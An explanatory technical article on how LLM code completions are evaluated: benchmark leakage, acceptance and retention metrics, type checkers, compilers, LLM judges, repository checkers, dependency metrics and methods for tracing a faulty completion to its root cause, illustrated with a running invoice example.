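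Code below the cursor can also reveal the answer. If a benchmark removes only the line that fetches the rate, the `return` line below it shows that the new variable must be called `rate`. A developer writing the function from top to bottom would not have written that `return` line yet.

Other files can reveal even more, which *SpecAgent* calls "future context leakage". In its example, a benchmark removes a function `save` from one file, but another file still imports and calls it. Deleting the call still leaves clues, because the import and a line that prints "saved" remain. Search tools in such benchmarks sometimes retrieved the tests that the completion had to pass. In the shop example, a test file might check that three items at 0.99 euros cost 3.56 euros with tax, from which the model could infer that it should round only the total.

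To measure the effect, the researchers had an agent rewrite each project as it might have looked before the function existed. They then compared the pass rates with and without the later code:

| Model | Later code removed | Later code visible |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 27.9% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.0% | 34.3% |

With the later code visible, the larger model solved 23% more tasks. Leakage may not explain the whole difference. In the second condition, the tool prepared its context when the developer requested the completion, so it may also have had information that a real tool would have, such as the function's name and description. The earlier versions of the projects were also artificial. The researchers knew of one public benchmark that avoids the problem, HumanEvo, but could not get it to run.

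Pass rates alone also don't show which errors the later code prevents. A visible call would mostly help with names and arguments, and a visible test with logic. A benchmark could avoid both problems by starting from the commit before the change and requiring the model to write everything the developer then added, including the import line.

### Acceptance and retention

Benchmarks can't show what developers do with a suggestion, so tool makers also measure use. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* defines three measures that JetBrains uses:

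- The **accept rate** is the number of accepted completions divided by the number shown.
- The **cancel rate** is the share of shown completions that the developer actively dismisses, for example with Escape. Typing on doesn't count.
- The **ratio of completed code** is the share of all characters written that came from completions.

Retention is the share of accepted code that is still there later. Studies differ in whether they count lines or characters and in how long they wait before checking.

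Published accept rates are often close to a third. JetBrains reports about 30%, and *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites around one third for Copilot at ZoomInfo. There is some evidence that better code leads to more acceptance. Wu and colleagues followed several versions of an in-house model for six months and found a rank correlation of 0.96 between the versions' *RepoMasterEval* scores and their accept rates. But they report results for only four versions, and the accept rate moved much less than the score. In Python, one version's test pass rate was 6.3 points higher than another's, and its accept rate was 1.4 points higher.

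The accept rate can also rise when the suggestions themselves haven't improved. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the code editor Cursor trained its model on users' reactions. In a simplified version of their method, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance that the developer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

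$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model learns to stay silent when that chance is below 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) shows that developers accepted about as many suggestions as before, assuming they typed as much. They saw fewer bad suggestions, which is an improvement, but they didn't get more good ones.

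Whether developers accept a suggestion also depends on how the editor displays it. *Smart Paste* (Nguyen, Herzog and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google feature that suggests edits to code a developer has just pasted. At first, a suggestion disappeared as soon as the developer moved the cursor or scrolled. Keeping each suggestion visible for at least two seconds raised the accept rate by 30.4%, with no change to the model. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) reports that accepted suggestions tended to involve developers and projects that had accepted more in the past, and older versions of the editor.

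Developers also accept wrong code. In *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 55 students solved a Java exercise with a completion tool that sometimes showed a deliberately wrong suggestion, such as `count--` where the student needed `count++`. Students who pressed Tab more often accepted more of the wrong suggestions, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Some of this correlation is expected, because a student who accepts nearly everything will also accept the errors. But a high accept rate can also come from careless reading. The students' accept rates were almost unrelated to how many tests their finished programs passed (correlation −0.10).

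Measuring retention helps identify some of the suggestions that developers accept and then delete. GitHub found that optimising Copilot for acceptance favoured short, simple suggestions, so it began to optimise for retained characters too. In October 2025 it reported a 12% higher accept rate and 20% more accepted and retained characters for its new model. Retention also reflects how people work. *Cracking CodeWhisperer*, a 2025 study of Amazon's assistant, reports that participants kept 39% of the suggested code lines in the first task, 58% in the second and 66% in the third, although the tasks got harder. The researchers suggest that the participants had come to trust the tool.

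Neither acceptance nor retention shows what kind of error a completion contains. A developer may reject `RATES.get_rate(...)` because the editor underlines it, or reject a correct line because it appeared too late. If the developer accepts the invented call and corrects the name, 30 of its 38 characters remain, but a correct line can also lose eight characters when the developer later renames a variable. Adding a missing import doesn't change the accepted line, so the line still counts as fully retained. The line that subtracts the tax also counts as fully retained until someone corrects the sign, and even then it keeps 51 of its 52 characters.

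## Automatic checks that identify the kind of error

Automatic checks can often distinguish an invented method from a wrong tax calculation, which a pass rate can't do. The checks, from least to most computation, are a parser, a type checker or linter, a compiler, a test run, and an LLM judge, which is a language model that decides whether a completion is correct.

The table shows eight faulty completions in the shop. Pyright is Microsoft's type checker for Python. The last column shows what happens when Python runs the line. `total` stands for `subtotal * (1 + rate)`, and the file already imports `truncate_amount`.

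| Completion | Pyright reports | Running the line |
|---|---|---|
| `RATES.get_rate(region, on_date)` | No such method | `AttributeError` |
| `round_amount(total, currency)`, not imported | Undefined name | `NameError` |
| `round_currency(total, currency)` | Undefined name | `NameError` |
| `RATES.lookup(region)` | Missing argument | `TypeError` |
| `from babel.numbers import get_currency_precision`, not declared | Nothing on the laptop | Works on the laptop, `ModuleNotFoundError` on the server |
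| `round(total, 2)` on a bill in yen | Nothing | Wrong amount |
| `truncate_amount(total, currency)` | Nothing | Wrong amount |
| `round_amount(subtotal * (1 - rate), currency)` | Nothing | Wrong amount |

### Parsing

A parser turns code into a tree of statements and expressions, and stops where the code breaks the language's grammar. It needs only the current file and takes milliseconds. It would reject `if a % 2 = 0:`, which a model produced by completing `if a % 2 =` with `0:`. It accepts all eight completions in the table because they are syntactically valid Python.

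The parser has to read the whole file with the completion inserted, because a correct completion such as `on_date)` isn't a valid program by itself. It therefore also reports errors in unfinished code elsewhere in the file, which is common while someone is typing. Wrong indentation causes false alarms too. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, examined 528 Python programs that a benchmark labels as buggy. Of these, 277 didn't compile, mostly because of indentation, and 28 of them were identical to a correct program apart from the spacing.

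### Type checkers and linters

A type checker finds each name's definition and infers the type of each expression. In the shop, Pyright follows the import to `rates.py`, infers that `RATES` is a `RateTable`, and finds that `RateTable` defines only `lookup`. It can report the invented method and the missing argument without running the code.

Pyright, like Python itself, gives the same message for `round_amount` and `round_currency`, so a tool still has to search the project to find out which name exists but wasn't imported and which was invented.

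Type checkers miss the most errors in untyped code, which Python allows. The parameter `lines` has no declared type, so Pyright can't determine which attributes a line has. It accepts `sum(line.price for line in lines)`, although the attribute is called `amount`. Mypy, another widely used type checker, skips functions without type annotations by default. `invoice_total` has no annotations, so Mypy would accept every faulty line of code in it.

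Most false alarms come from names that don't exist until the program runs or is built, such as the option `args.rand_seed` or the new field `tax_id` in a class that Protocol Buffers generates.

A linter such as Pylint, which looks for suspicious code, can point to some logic errors indirectly. Pylint warns about an unused parameter `currency` if the model writes `round(total, 2)`, and about an unused variable `total` if the model computes `total` but then returns `round_amount(subtotal, currency)`. Neither warning proves an error, because correct code can also leave a parameter or variable unused.

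*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* measured how well type checkers find errors in code that uses third-party libraries. The table shows the results for code written by GPT-4, with o3-mini as an LLM judge for comparison. Precision is the share of flagged programs that had an error, and recall is the share of faulty programs that the tool flagged.

| Benchmark | Mypy, precision / recall | Pyright, precision / recall | o3-mini, precision / recall |
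|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 16% / 23% | 50% / 62% | 55% / 43% |
| ODEX | 43% / 81% | 43% / 82% | 79% / 32% |
| BigCodeBench | 24% / 9% | 34% / 20% | 57% / 11% |

A flag also doesn't mean that the tool found the actual problem. The researchers examined 600 programs that had failed with an error typical of invented library features, 200 from each benchmark. Mypy or Pyright flagged 19% of the ODEX programs, but only 4% for the right reason. The figures were 57% and 38% on DS-1000, and 23% and 10% on BigCodeBench. Counting flags would therefore overstate how many errors these tools identify.

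The researchers estimate that static analysis could detect at most 77% of these failures on DS-1000, 70.5% on ODEX and 48.5% on BigCodeBench. Some types depend on the data, for example when an operation returns one kind of object for a single column of a table and another for two. Libraries' published type descriptions are also often too loose. The call `np.random.choice(a=[(3, 3), (3, 4)])` fails because `a` must be one-dimensional, but NumPy's type description doesn't include the number of dimensions.

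### Compilers

Compiling Python checks little beyond the grammar. Compilers for languages such as Java, C# and Rust also check types, and they have more type information because programmers must declare most types. A Java version of the shop wouldn't compile with any of the first four completions in the table. It also wouldn't compile with the undeclared package if the build machine starts with only the declared ones.

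Compiler messages do not distinguish missing imports from invented names either. Java reports "cannot find symbol" both for a class that exists but was not imported and for a class that does not exist.

A compiler check also needs a project that otherwise builds. If a colleague has left another file half-finished, or the build hasn't regenerated the invoice classes, a correct completion fails the check. Code that compiles can still contain logic errors. In *ComBench*, 64 repairs by GPT-5 compiled but no longer did what the developers intended.

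### Running the code

Running the code gives the most direct evidence, and in Python the class of the error suggests what went wrong. But other mistakes can raise the same class:

| Error class | Invented name that raises it | Another mistake that raises it |
|---|---|---|
| `AttributeError` | A method that doesn't exist | A real method called on an empty value (`None`) |
| `TypeError` | A parameter that doesn't exist | A missing argument, or adding a number to a list |
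| `NameError` | A variable that doesn't exist | A real function without its import |
| `ImportError` | A module that doesn't exist | A real package that isn't installed |

`ModuleNotFoundError` is a special case of `ImportError`. Errors can also come from unclear task descriptions, which the researchers blamed for 37% of the ODEX failures and 34% of the BigCodeBench failures in the sample of 600. In one case, the prompt specified a "Dataset", the model wrote code for a table, and the test supplied a plain array.

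Running code tests only the lines that Python reaches, and the program can hide an error that does occur:

```python
    try:
        rate = RATES.get_rate(region, on_date)
    except Exception:
        rate = 0
```

This code catches the `AttributeError` and bills every customer without tax. A test would report a wrong amount, so a tool that relies on error classes would misclassify the invented method as a logic error. Running an unreviewed completion can also have side effects, such as sending a real invoice, so it should be done in an isolated environment.

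### A benchmark of verified errors

*DELULU* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) uses error classes to build a benchmark of invented names. It has 1,951 samples in seven languages (C++, C#, Go, Java, Python, Rust and TypeScript). Each sample consists of the code before and after a gap, the right completion, and a wrong version that differs from it in one element. Some gaps have several wrong versions, so the samples cover 950 different gaps.

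| Type of error | Expected error class | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Invented method | `AttributeError` | 461 |
| Invented parameter | `TypeError` | 435 |
| Undefined variable | `NameError` | 577 |
| Invented import | `ImportError` | 478 |

Compiled languages such as C++ don't have these classes, so there the names must stand for the matching compiler errors.

The researchers built the benchmark in five stages and then reviewed it by hand:

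1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took real code from GitHub and wrote a plausible wrong version of each completion.
2. Four other models judged the right and the wrong versions separately.
3. A program grouped the judges' mistakes and searched for similar code, which supplied harder samples for the next round. The researchers ran three rounds.
4. Each sample got one point for every judge that accepted the wrong version and half a point for every judge that rejected the right one. Samples with less than one point dropped out.
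5. Each remaining sample ran in a container, an isolated environment with its own packages. The right version had to run without errors, and the wrong version had to fail with the expected class.

Three experts then reviewed 1,957 samples. They rejected six and edited the wrong version in 207, which then went through the container check again.

This procedure removed many bad labels. Before the container check, GPT-5.2-Codex judged both versions correctly in 56% of the import pairs. On the finished benchmark it did so in 75%, although the selection had favoured difficult pairs, so some of the original "wrong" versions were probably valid code.

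The error class still doesn't guarantee that the label is correct. In the published example of an invented method, the wrong version replaces `route` with `endpoint`. The error message is that `endpoint()` got an unexpected argument, which is typical of a `TypeError` and implies that a function of that name exists. In the example of an invented import, the wrong version is `from Pillow import Image`, which uses a real package's install name instead of its import name.

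Erfanian and colleagues tested eleven open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier. A completion passed if the file then compiled and ran without errors. Completions from the best model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, passed for 84.5% of the gaps. Its pass rate was lowest for imports (77.1%), followed by methods (85.1%), undefined variables (90.0%) and parameters (90.6%). A model can often infer a variable or parameter from the surrounding code, but it must have learned in training which modules a package contains.

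Completions can also fail without inventing a name. StarCoder2-7B passed for only 19.3% of the gaps, largely because it kept writing after the completion should have ended. Another measure, the "hallucination rate", is the share of completions that resemble the wrong version more than the right one. The best model's rate was 1.0%, but this measure doesn't count invented names that don't resemble the planted one.

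A completion can also pass without being correct. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B matched the reference exactly in 54% of the samples, and in roughly another 30% its code ran but differed from the reference. The benchmark deliberately excludes logic errors, such as subtracting a tax that should be added, because detecting them would require tests or human judgement for each project.

The benchmark also keeps only files that work by themselves, about 5% of those the researchers collected. It would exclude `invoice.py`, which imports `rates.py`, and with it any call to `RATES.lookup`. Names from a project's other files are largely untested. Almost all the difficulty comes from the language and its public libraries, which a model may have seen in training.

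Loading a Python file runs its import lines, decorators and class bodies, but not its function bodies. If the containers only load each file, the Python samples can't include calls inside ordinary functions, where developers request many completions.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge reads the code and gives a verdict. It needs no build or tests, and unlike the other checks it can notice a logic error without a test. Erfanian and colleagues showed eight judges both versions of each sample, one at a time. They counted a pair as correct only if the judge accepted the right version and rejected the wrong one. Otherwise a judge that approved everything would score 100% on the right versions. These are five of the eight:

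| Judge | Accepted the right version | Rejected the wrong version | Both | Both, imports only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98.2% | 93.8% | 92.1% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 96.9% | 91.2% | 88.2% | 75.4% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 98.8% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 86.5% | 82.8% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.1% | 71.6% | 52.3% | 48.7% |

The eight models do not include the newest ones of late 2026. GPT-5.2-Codex was also one of the four judges whose mistakes determined which samples were kept, and this probably lowers its score.

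Errors are much rarer in real completions than in these pairs, so a judge's false alarms matter more. Suppose 50 of 1,000 completions contain an invented name and the other 950 are correct. At the rates in the table, Claude 4.5 Opus would flag 47 of the 50 and 17 of the 950, so 73% of its warnings would be justified. GPT-4o-mini would flag 36 of the 50 and 199 of the 950, so only 15% of its warnings would be justified.

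Judges do worst on imports, which a program can check exactly by looking up the package and its modules. They also do badly on the shop's private names. A judge given only `invoice.py` has no more information about `RateTable` than the model that wrote `get_rate`, so the name is just as plausible to it. Judges are more useful for errors that produce no message.

Farrag had six small current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, review short Python and Java programs against written requirements. Most of the faulty programs contained a single planted bug. When the models gave only a verdict, they accepted 1.0% of the faulty programs and rejected 10.6% of the correct ones. GLM 5.3 Flash rejected the fewest correct programs (1.9%) and GPT-6 Luna the most (24.8%).

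Many of these apparent false alarms were real bugs. Checking the disputed cases revealed defects, such as integer overflow in Java, in 79 programs that had passed the benchmark's tests. With corrected labels, the models rejected only 3.7% of the correct programs. In one group of 39 newly discovered defects, a model had already identified 29.

Asking the models to explain the verdict and propose a fix raised false rejections from 3.7% to 5.9%. Of the fixes proposed for programs that were correct under the new labels, 29% failed the tests or didn't run.

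LLM judges have improved quickly. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) found that models such as GPT-4o judged code correctly in only 52% to 78% of cases. Part of this shortfall in accuracy comes from the labels. Farrag discovered that the code that verified one of the benchmarks defined its tests but never ran them.

These reviews were easier than judging a completion because each program came with a written requirement. Without one, a judge reading `invoice_total` could assume a different rounding rule and report a correct completion as a logic error.

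### Checking the repository as a graph

Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, built a checker for errors that involve several files. They use "patchwork" for code whose parts look correct separately but don't fit together. The checker represents a project as eight graphs, including an import graph that links files to the modules they use, a call graph that links calls to functions, and a dependency graph that links imports to declared packages.

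Several rules concern the errors in the shop. Every name must lead to a definition, and every call must fit the function's declared parameters. Every outside package must appear in the project's dependency list. If a package isn't listed, the program searches the registry to distinguish undeclared packages from invented ones. Other rules cover matters such as missing configuration settings and functions that sometimes return nothing.

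The researchers took 60 tasks from ten open-source projects and had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, write 336 solutions. The checker reported 67 problems:

| Problem | Found by the checker | Also found by type checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing files, fields or return values | 29 | 2 |
| Files that disagree about shared data or wiring | 18 | 0 |
| Configuration settings that nobody declared | 12 | 0 |
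| Undeclared or invented packages | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong calls to internal functions | 3 | 0 |
| Unresolved names | 2 | 0 |

Tests, security scanners and simple text patterns found none of the 67 problems, and standard tools together missed 65 (97%). But only eight of the problems concern packages, internal calls or unresolved names, and some of these may come from the same mistake. The published algorithm reports a wrong internal call only if the call goes to a module that failed the package check, so one invented package can produce a package error, an unresolved name and a wrong call. The counts are consistent with this, since package errors and wrong calls appear in equal numbers under each of the four prompting methods.

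By that algorithm, the outdated call `RATES.lookup(region)` would go unnoticed, because `rates.py` is a real module. Pyright reports it immediately.

The comparison with standard tools has other weaknesses. The researchers ran it before installing the projects' packages, and note that installing them could have revealed the three package errors. Mypy normally reports an import it can't find, so its settings probably explain why it found no package errors. The projects' tests may never have run the new code. The researchers also didn't plant known errors, so they can't tell how many the checker missed.

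Mothukuri and Parizi manually confirmed the 20 findings about settings, packages, calls and names. For the other 47, they adjusted the checker until its false alarms disappeared, so the lack of false alarms is little evidence of how it would perform on new code.

They also ran the checker on 43 public projects that AI tools had written, and it reported 1,152 problems in 35 of them. Of these problems, 474 concerned packages, and they don't report checking those 474 by hand. The checker doesn't distinguish install names from import names in Python, so it raises false alarms for packages such as `PyYAML` (imported as `yaml`). One of their examples is the import `@vercel/analytics/next`. This is a path inside the real package `@vercel/analytics`, so the warning would be false if the project declares that package.

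The checker takes a median of 47 milliseconds per file, which is fast enough to run before an editor shows a completion.

### Measuring the use of project code

Some benchmarks measure whether a model uses the project's own functions. Le Hai, Nguyen and Bui (2024), in *REPOEXEC*, put the definitions that the reference uses into the prompt and then count how many of them the model uses. Their dependency invocation rate is

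$$DIR = \frac{|D_g \cap D_s|}{|D_s|}$$

where $D_s$ is the set of project names that the reference depends on and $D_g$ the set of names in the generated code. In the shop, $D_s$ contains `RATES` and `round_amount`. A completion that uses `RATES` but rounds with `round(total, 2)` scores 1/2.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Use Autocompletion Tools in Repository-Level Code Generation*, define two more metrics. Dependency coverage compares expressions such as `RATES.lookup` instead of single names, and adds them up over all $N$ functions in the test:

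$$DepCov = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |EXP(\hat{y}_i) \cap DEP(y_i)|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |DEP(y_i)|}$$

$DEP(y_i)$ is the set of project expressions in the reference, and $EXP(\hat{y}_i)$ the set of all expressions in the completion. The static validity rate is the share of generated functions in which Pylint finds no syntax error, undefined variable or missing member:

$$ValRate = \frac{\text{functions without these errors}}{N}$$

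The table shows the metrics for six versions of `invoice_total`. Coverage is based on two project expressions, `RATES.lookup` and `round_amount`, without their arguments. Except where noted, the rest of each function matches the reference.

| Version | Result | Invocation rate | Coverage | Statically valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference | Right | 2/2 | 2/2 | Yes |
| A copy of the code inside `round_amount`, instead of a call | Right | 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes |
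| `RATES.get_rate(region, on_date)` | Crashes | 2/2 | 1/2 | No |
| `RATES.lookup(region)` | Crashes | 2/2 | 2/2 | Yes |
| `1 - rate` | Wrong bill | 2/2 | 2/2 | Yes |
| `pass`, which does nothing | No bill | 0/2 | 0/2 | Yes |

The version that subtracts the tax gets full marks on all three metrics, while the version with copied rounding code loses points even though it bills correctly. The outdated call also gets full marks, because Pylint reports missing arguments under a separate heading. A count of outdated calls, like the one by Weng and colleagues, would catch it. An import of an invented module would also count as valid, since import errors aren't on the list.

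Published results show that these metrics can improve without a similar gain in correctness. When Le Hai and colleagues changed the prompt for WizardCoder-13B from plain code to written instructions, the model's invocation rate rose from 62.9% to 67.3%, but its pass rate fell from 34.3% to 26.2%. They also trained CodeLlama-13B to use the functions it was given, which raised its invocation rate from 62.3% to 68.9% but its pass rate by only 0.2 points. They observed that some models called the right functions in overly complex, incorrect code, while others wrote correct code but duplicated functions that were in the prompt.

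Wang and colleagues built a tool, TOOLGEN, that lets a model choose names from an editor's completion list while it writes. They measured static validity on 12,406 functions and ran tests on another 176:

| Model | Static validity, without and with the list | Additional functions that passed tests |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | 50.4% and 79.5% | 0 of 176 |
| CodeT5 | 47.3% and 70.6% | 2 of 176 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 49.7% and 72.0% | 3 of 176 |

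These models are old and small, and most of the functions they generated failed for other reasons. With CodeGPT, the list prevented many undefined names but made no additional functions correct. Dependency coverage stayed low throughout, and for CodeLlama it rose from 14.0% to 18.4%.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs*, present MARIN, a tool that restricts a model to the methods available in a Java project. They count errors in single calls, each of which can have a wrong name and a wrong parameter pattern. For $n$ calls $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the micro hallucination number is the average number of wrong elements, and the macro hallucination rate is the share of calls with at least one:

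$$MiHN = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{wrong elements in } a_i}{n} \qquad MaHR = \frac{\text{calls with a wrong element}}{n}$$

Suppose a model completes the tax lookup four times and writes `lookup(region, on_date)`, `get_rate(region, on_date)`, `lookup()` and `get_rate()`. The calls have 0, 1, 1 and 2 wrong elements, so the micro number is 4/4 = 1 wrong element per call. The macro rate is 3/4 because three of the four calls have at least one wrong element.

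The definition doesn't make clear whether "wrong" means that the method doesn't exist or that the developers called a different one, but the results suggest the latter. The main results table also gives the share of calls with the same method name as the reference, and in every row this share and the macro rate add up to between 100% and 104%. If the metric counted only methods that don't exist, neither figure would include calls to real methods that differ from the reference, and many of the sums should fall below 100%.

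MARIN's own scores also suggest that a call to a real alternative counts as a hallucination. MARIN allows only names from the project, but its macro hallucination rate is still between 10% and 29%.

In their preliminary test on 200 calls from a project at Huawei, four small models had a macro rate of 12.75% for third-party libraries and 85.25% for the project's own methods. If the same definition applies, the 85.25% includes calls to real methods that the developers didn't choose, so the share of invented names is lower.

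Wrong code can also have a macro rate of zero. MARIN's restriction on parameters only distinguishes calls with arguments from calls without them. If the metric does the same, `RATES.lookup(on_date, region)` is not counted as an error, because its name and pattern are right even though its arguments are in the wrong order.

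## Tracing a low-quality completion to its root cause

The label on a wrong completion doesn't reveal its root cause. To label `RATES.get_rate(region, on_date)` a non-existent reference, a reviewer needs only the completion and the project. The cause also depends on the prompt, the model and the random draws during sampling, none of which show in the finished line. The same line can have at least three histories:

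| Text from other files in the prompt | Why the model wrote `get_rate` | What would have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about `RateTable` | It guessed a common name | Adding the definition of `lookup` |
| The definition of `lookup` and the call `SHIPPING.get_rate(region, weight)` | It copied the shipping call | Removing the shipping call |
| The definition of `lookup` | The sampling happened to pick an unlikely token | Running the model again |

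The three lines are identical, so a rule that derived the cause from the label would give them all the same cause and be wrong about at least two. A label can still make one cause more likely. For example, a call that would have been correct before the last commit suggests that the prompt contained an old snippet. In the experiment by Weng and colleagues, the models wrote such calls only when the prompt contained an old snippet.

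### Changing one condition and running the model again

To test a suspected cause, a team changes that one condition, keeps everything else the same and reruns the model. Weng and colleagues did this when they kept the task fixed and swapped the current snippet for an old one. For a completion that has already gone wrong, the procedure has six steps:

1. Save the exact prompt, the model version, the sampling settings, the commit, any unsaved edits and the date of the search index. Save the model's raw answer too, because if it was correct and the editor cut it short, the editor caused the error.
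2. Run the saved prompt again, for example 20 times. If most of the answers are correct, the cause was chance.
3. Add the definition that the completion needed. If that repairs it, the definition was absent.
4. Remove the retrieved snippets one at a time. If the completion improves without a certain snippet, that snippet was misleading.
5. Rebuild the search index from the current files and repeat the search. If only this repairs the completion, or if it replaces an old copy with the current one, the context was outdated.
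6. Give the saved prompt to a stronger model. If that model succeeds and the prompt held everything needed, the first model failed to use its context or reasoned badly.

Each change starts from the saved prompt. If none of them helps, the project may not contain the information needed, such as whether the shop rounds each line of a bill.

The repeated runs in step 2 reduce the risk of mistaking a lucky completion for a repair. Suppose a model gets a line right 40% of the time, whatever the prompt contains. If a team tries five changes and runs each one once, the probability of at least one apparent repair is $1 - 0.6^5$, or 92%. Even with 20 runs per condition, a team can reliably detect only large differences. If 9 of 20 runs succeed before a change and 12 of 20 after it, the difference is 15 percentage points with a standard error of about 16, so it could easily be chance.

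The spread of the answers also helps to find the cause. In the CARET experiments, Wang and colleagues drew ten completions per task from DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. When at least nine of the ten were the same, that answer was correct on 72% to 89% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. When no answer appeared more than twice, the most common one was correct on only 2% to 8%. Scattered answers usually mean that the model is guessing, so the next step is to look for a missing definition. If the model gives the same wrong answer almost every time, something is causing that particular error, such as a misleading snippet or a strong habit from training.

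Some tools always pick the most likely token, so rerunning them gives the same answer each time. With these tools, the team has to turn on random sampling for the test to find out how likely the model was to produce the correct answer.

With ten retrieved snippets, the procedure has 14 conditions (the saved prompt, the added definition, ten removals, the new index and the new model), or 280 completions per failure. These cost less than 280 separate completions would, because the model has to process each condition's long prompt only once. Wang and colleagues found that ten samples from one prompt cost about 1.1 times as much as a single completion.

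### The method applied to the shop

Suppose the model wrote `RATES.get_rate(region, on_date)` and the saved prompt held two snippets, the shipping call and part of the sales report. These are invented results for 20 runs per condition:

| Condition | Correct calls | Most common wrong call |
|---|---|---|
| Saved prompt | 1 of 20 | `get_rate(region, on_date)` |
| Definition of `lookup` added | 18 of 20 | `get_rate(region, on_date)` |
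| Unrelated definition of the same length added | 1 of 20 | `get_rate(region, on_date)` |
| Shipping call removed | 2 of 20 | `get_tax_rate(region, on_date)` |
| Sales report removed | 1 of 20 | `get_rate(region, on_date)` |
| Index rebuilt | 1 of 20 | `get_rate(region, on_date)` |
| Stronger model | 1 of 20 | `get_rate(region, on_date)` |

The absent definition is the root cause. Adding the unrelated definition was a control. It shows that the repair came from the content of the added text and not from lengthening the prompt, which can push other text out. Removing the shipping call produced a different wrong name, so that snippet explains why the model wrote `get_rate`, but not why it didn't write the right name. Rebuilding the index didn't help either, so the team should improve the search, which misses `rates.py` even with a current index.

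The same tests can separate logic errors with different causes. If a model wrongly rounds a bill in yen to two decimal places with `round(total, 2)`, and adding the definition of `round_amount` to the prompt fixes the completion, the cause was the missing definition, even though the error is labelled a logic error. If the prompt already contained the definition and a stronger model uses it, the first model failed to use its context.

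### When two changes each repair the completion

Two repairs can address the same cause. Suppose the prompt contains an old copy of `rates.py`, in which `lookup` takes only `region`. Adding the current definition to the prompt repairs the completion. Rebuilding the index also repairs it, because that puts the current definition into the prompt. Fixing the index is the better repair because it also prevents other errors.

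An error can have two independent fixes. If the prompt contains both the definition of `lookup` and the shipping call, removing the shipping call may correct the line, and so may using a stronger model that isn't misled by it. If either change would have corrected the line, the misleading snippet and the model's tendency to follow it are both root causes. The team should record both, then choose a fix by its cost and by how many other failures it repairs.

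Sometimes no single change corrects a completion, and the team has to make two changes together. If two snippets call `get_rate` and the team removes only one, the other still misleads the model. A completion that needs `lookup` and `round_amount` stays wrong until the prompt contains both definitions.

### Labels and causes in a batch of 100 failures

The following numbers are invented. A team labels 100 wrong completions, runs the tests on each, and records which change repaired it:

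| Label | Absent definition | Misleading snippet | Outdated snippet | Only a stronger model helped | Chance | Nothing helped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent reference | 14 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 24 |
| Missing dependency | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Wrong arguments | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Logic error | 19 | 7 | 2 | 14 | 4 | 6 | 52 |
| **Total** | 42 | 13 | 10 | 21 | 8 | 6 | 100 |

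Logic errors are the largest group, but changes to the context repaired 28 of the 52, and only 14 needed a stronger model. Across all labels, better context would repair 65 failures, and only a stronger model would repair another 21. A survey that reports only labels gives only the totals on the right. Those totals would be the same if 40 of the 52 logic errors had needed a stronger model, but the team would then reach the opposite conclusion.

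The order of the tests also affects the count in each column. If a stronger model would have repaired 8 of the 13 failures with a misleading snippet, a team that tried the stronger model first and stopped at the first repair would attribute 29 failures to the model instead of 21. It is safer to run every test on every failure and report how often the repairs overlap.

### Scoring the influence of each snippet

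Removing a snippet and checking whether the answer becomes correct is a coarse test, because a snippet can make the right answer much more likely without making it the most likely. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact-driven Context Filtering For Cross-file Code Completion*, measure the change in probability directly. Let $\ell_0$ be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the reference completion after reading only the current file, and $\ell_i$ the same logarithm when the prompt also contains snippet $i$. The score of the snippet is

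$$s_i = \frac{\ell_i - \ell_0}{|\ell_0|}$$

The published formula leaves out the absolute value in the denominator. Log probabilities are negative, so without the absolute value a helpful snippet would get a negative score. A snippet counts as positive if its score is above 10%, negative if below −5%, and neutral otherwise.

Suppose the model gives the line `rate = RATES.lookup(region, on_date)` a probability of 0.03 when it sees only `invoice.py`:

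| Snippet added | Probability of the line | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of `lookup` | 0.60 | +85% | Positive |
| Sales report | 0.031 | +1% | Neutral |
| Shipping call | 0.02 | −12% | Negative |

Li and colleagues scored ten snippets, found by word overlap, for each function call in a Python benchmark. Only 15% of the snippets helped and 5.6% did harm, but the harmful ones appeared in about a fifth of the tasks. About half the tasks had no helpful snippet at all. The researchers then had the small model StarCoderBase-3B complete the calls with different selections:

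| Snippets in the prompt | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| All ten | 47.27% |
| Only the positive ones | 49.47% |
| All except the negative ones | 49.96% |
| All except the neutral ones | 47.02% |

Neutral snippets made almost no difference, and removing the negative ones added less than three points. The researchers also trained the model to sort the snippets without the reference, and it reached 50.59%. That is slightly higher than the score with any selection that used the reference, so the extra training on completions probably helped too.

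Computing the score requires the model's probabilities, which commercial services generally don't expose. The score also measures only how likely the reference becomes, so a snippet that led the model to a correct but different line could get a negative score.

### Snippets that work together or conflict

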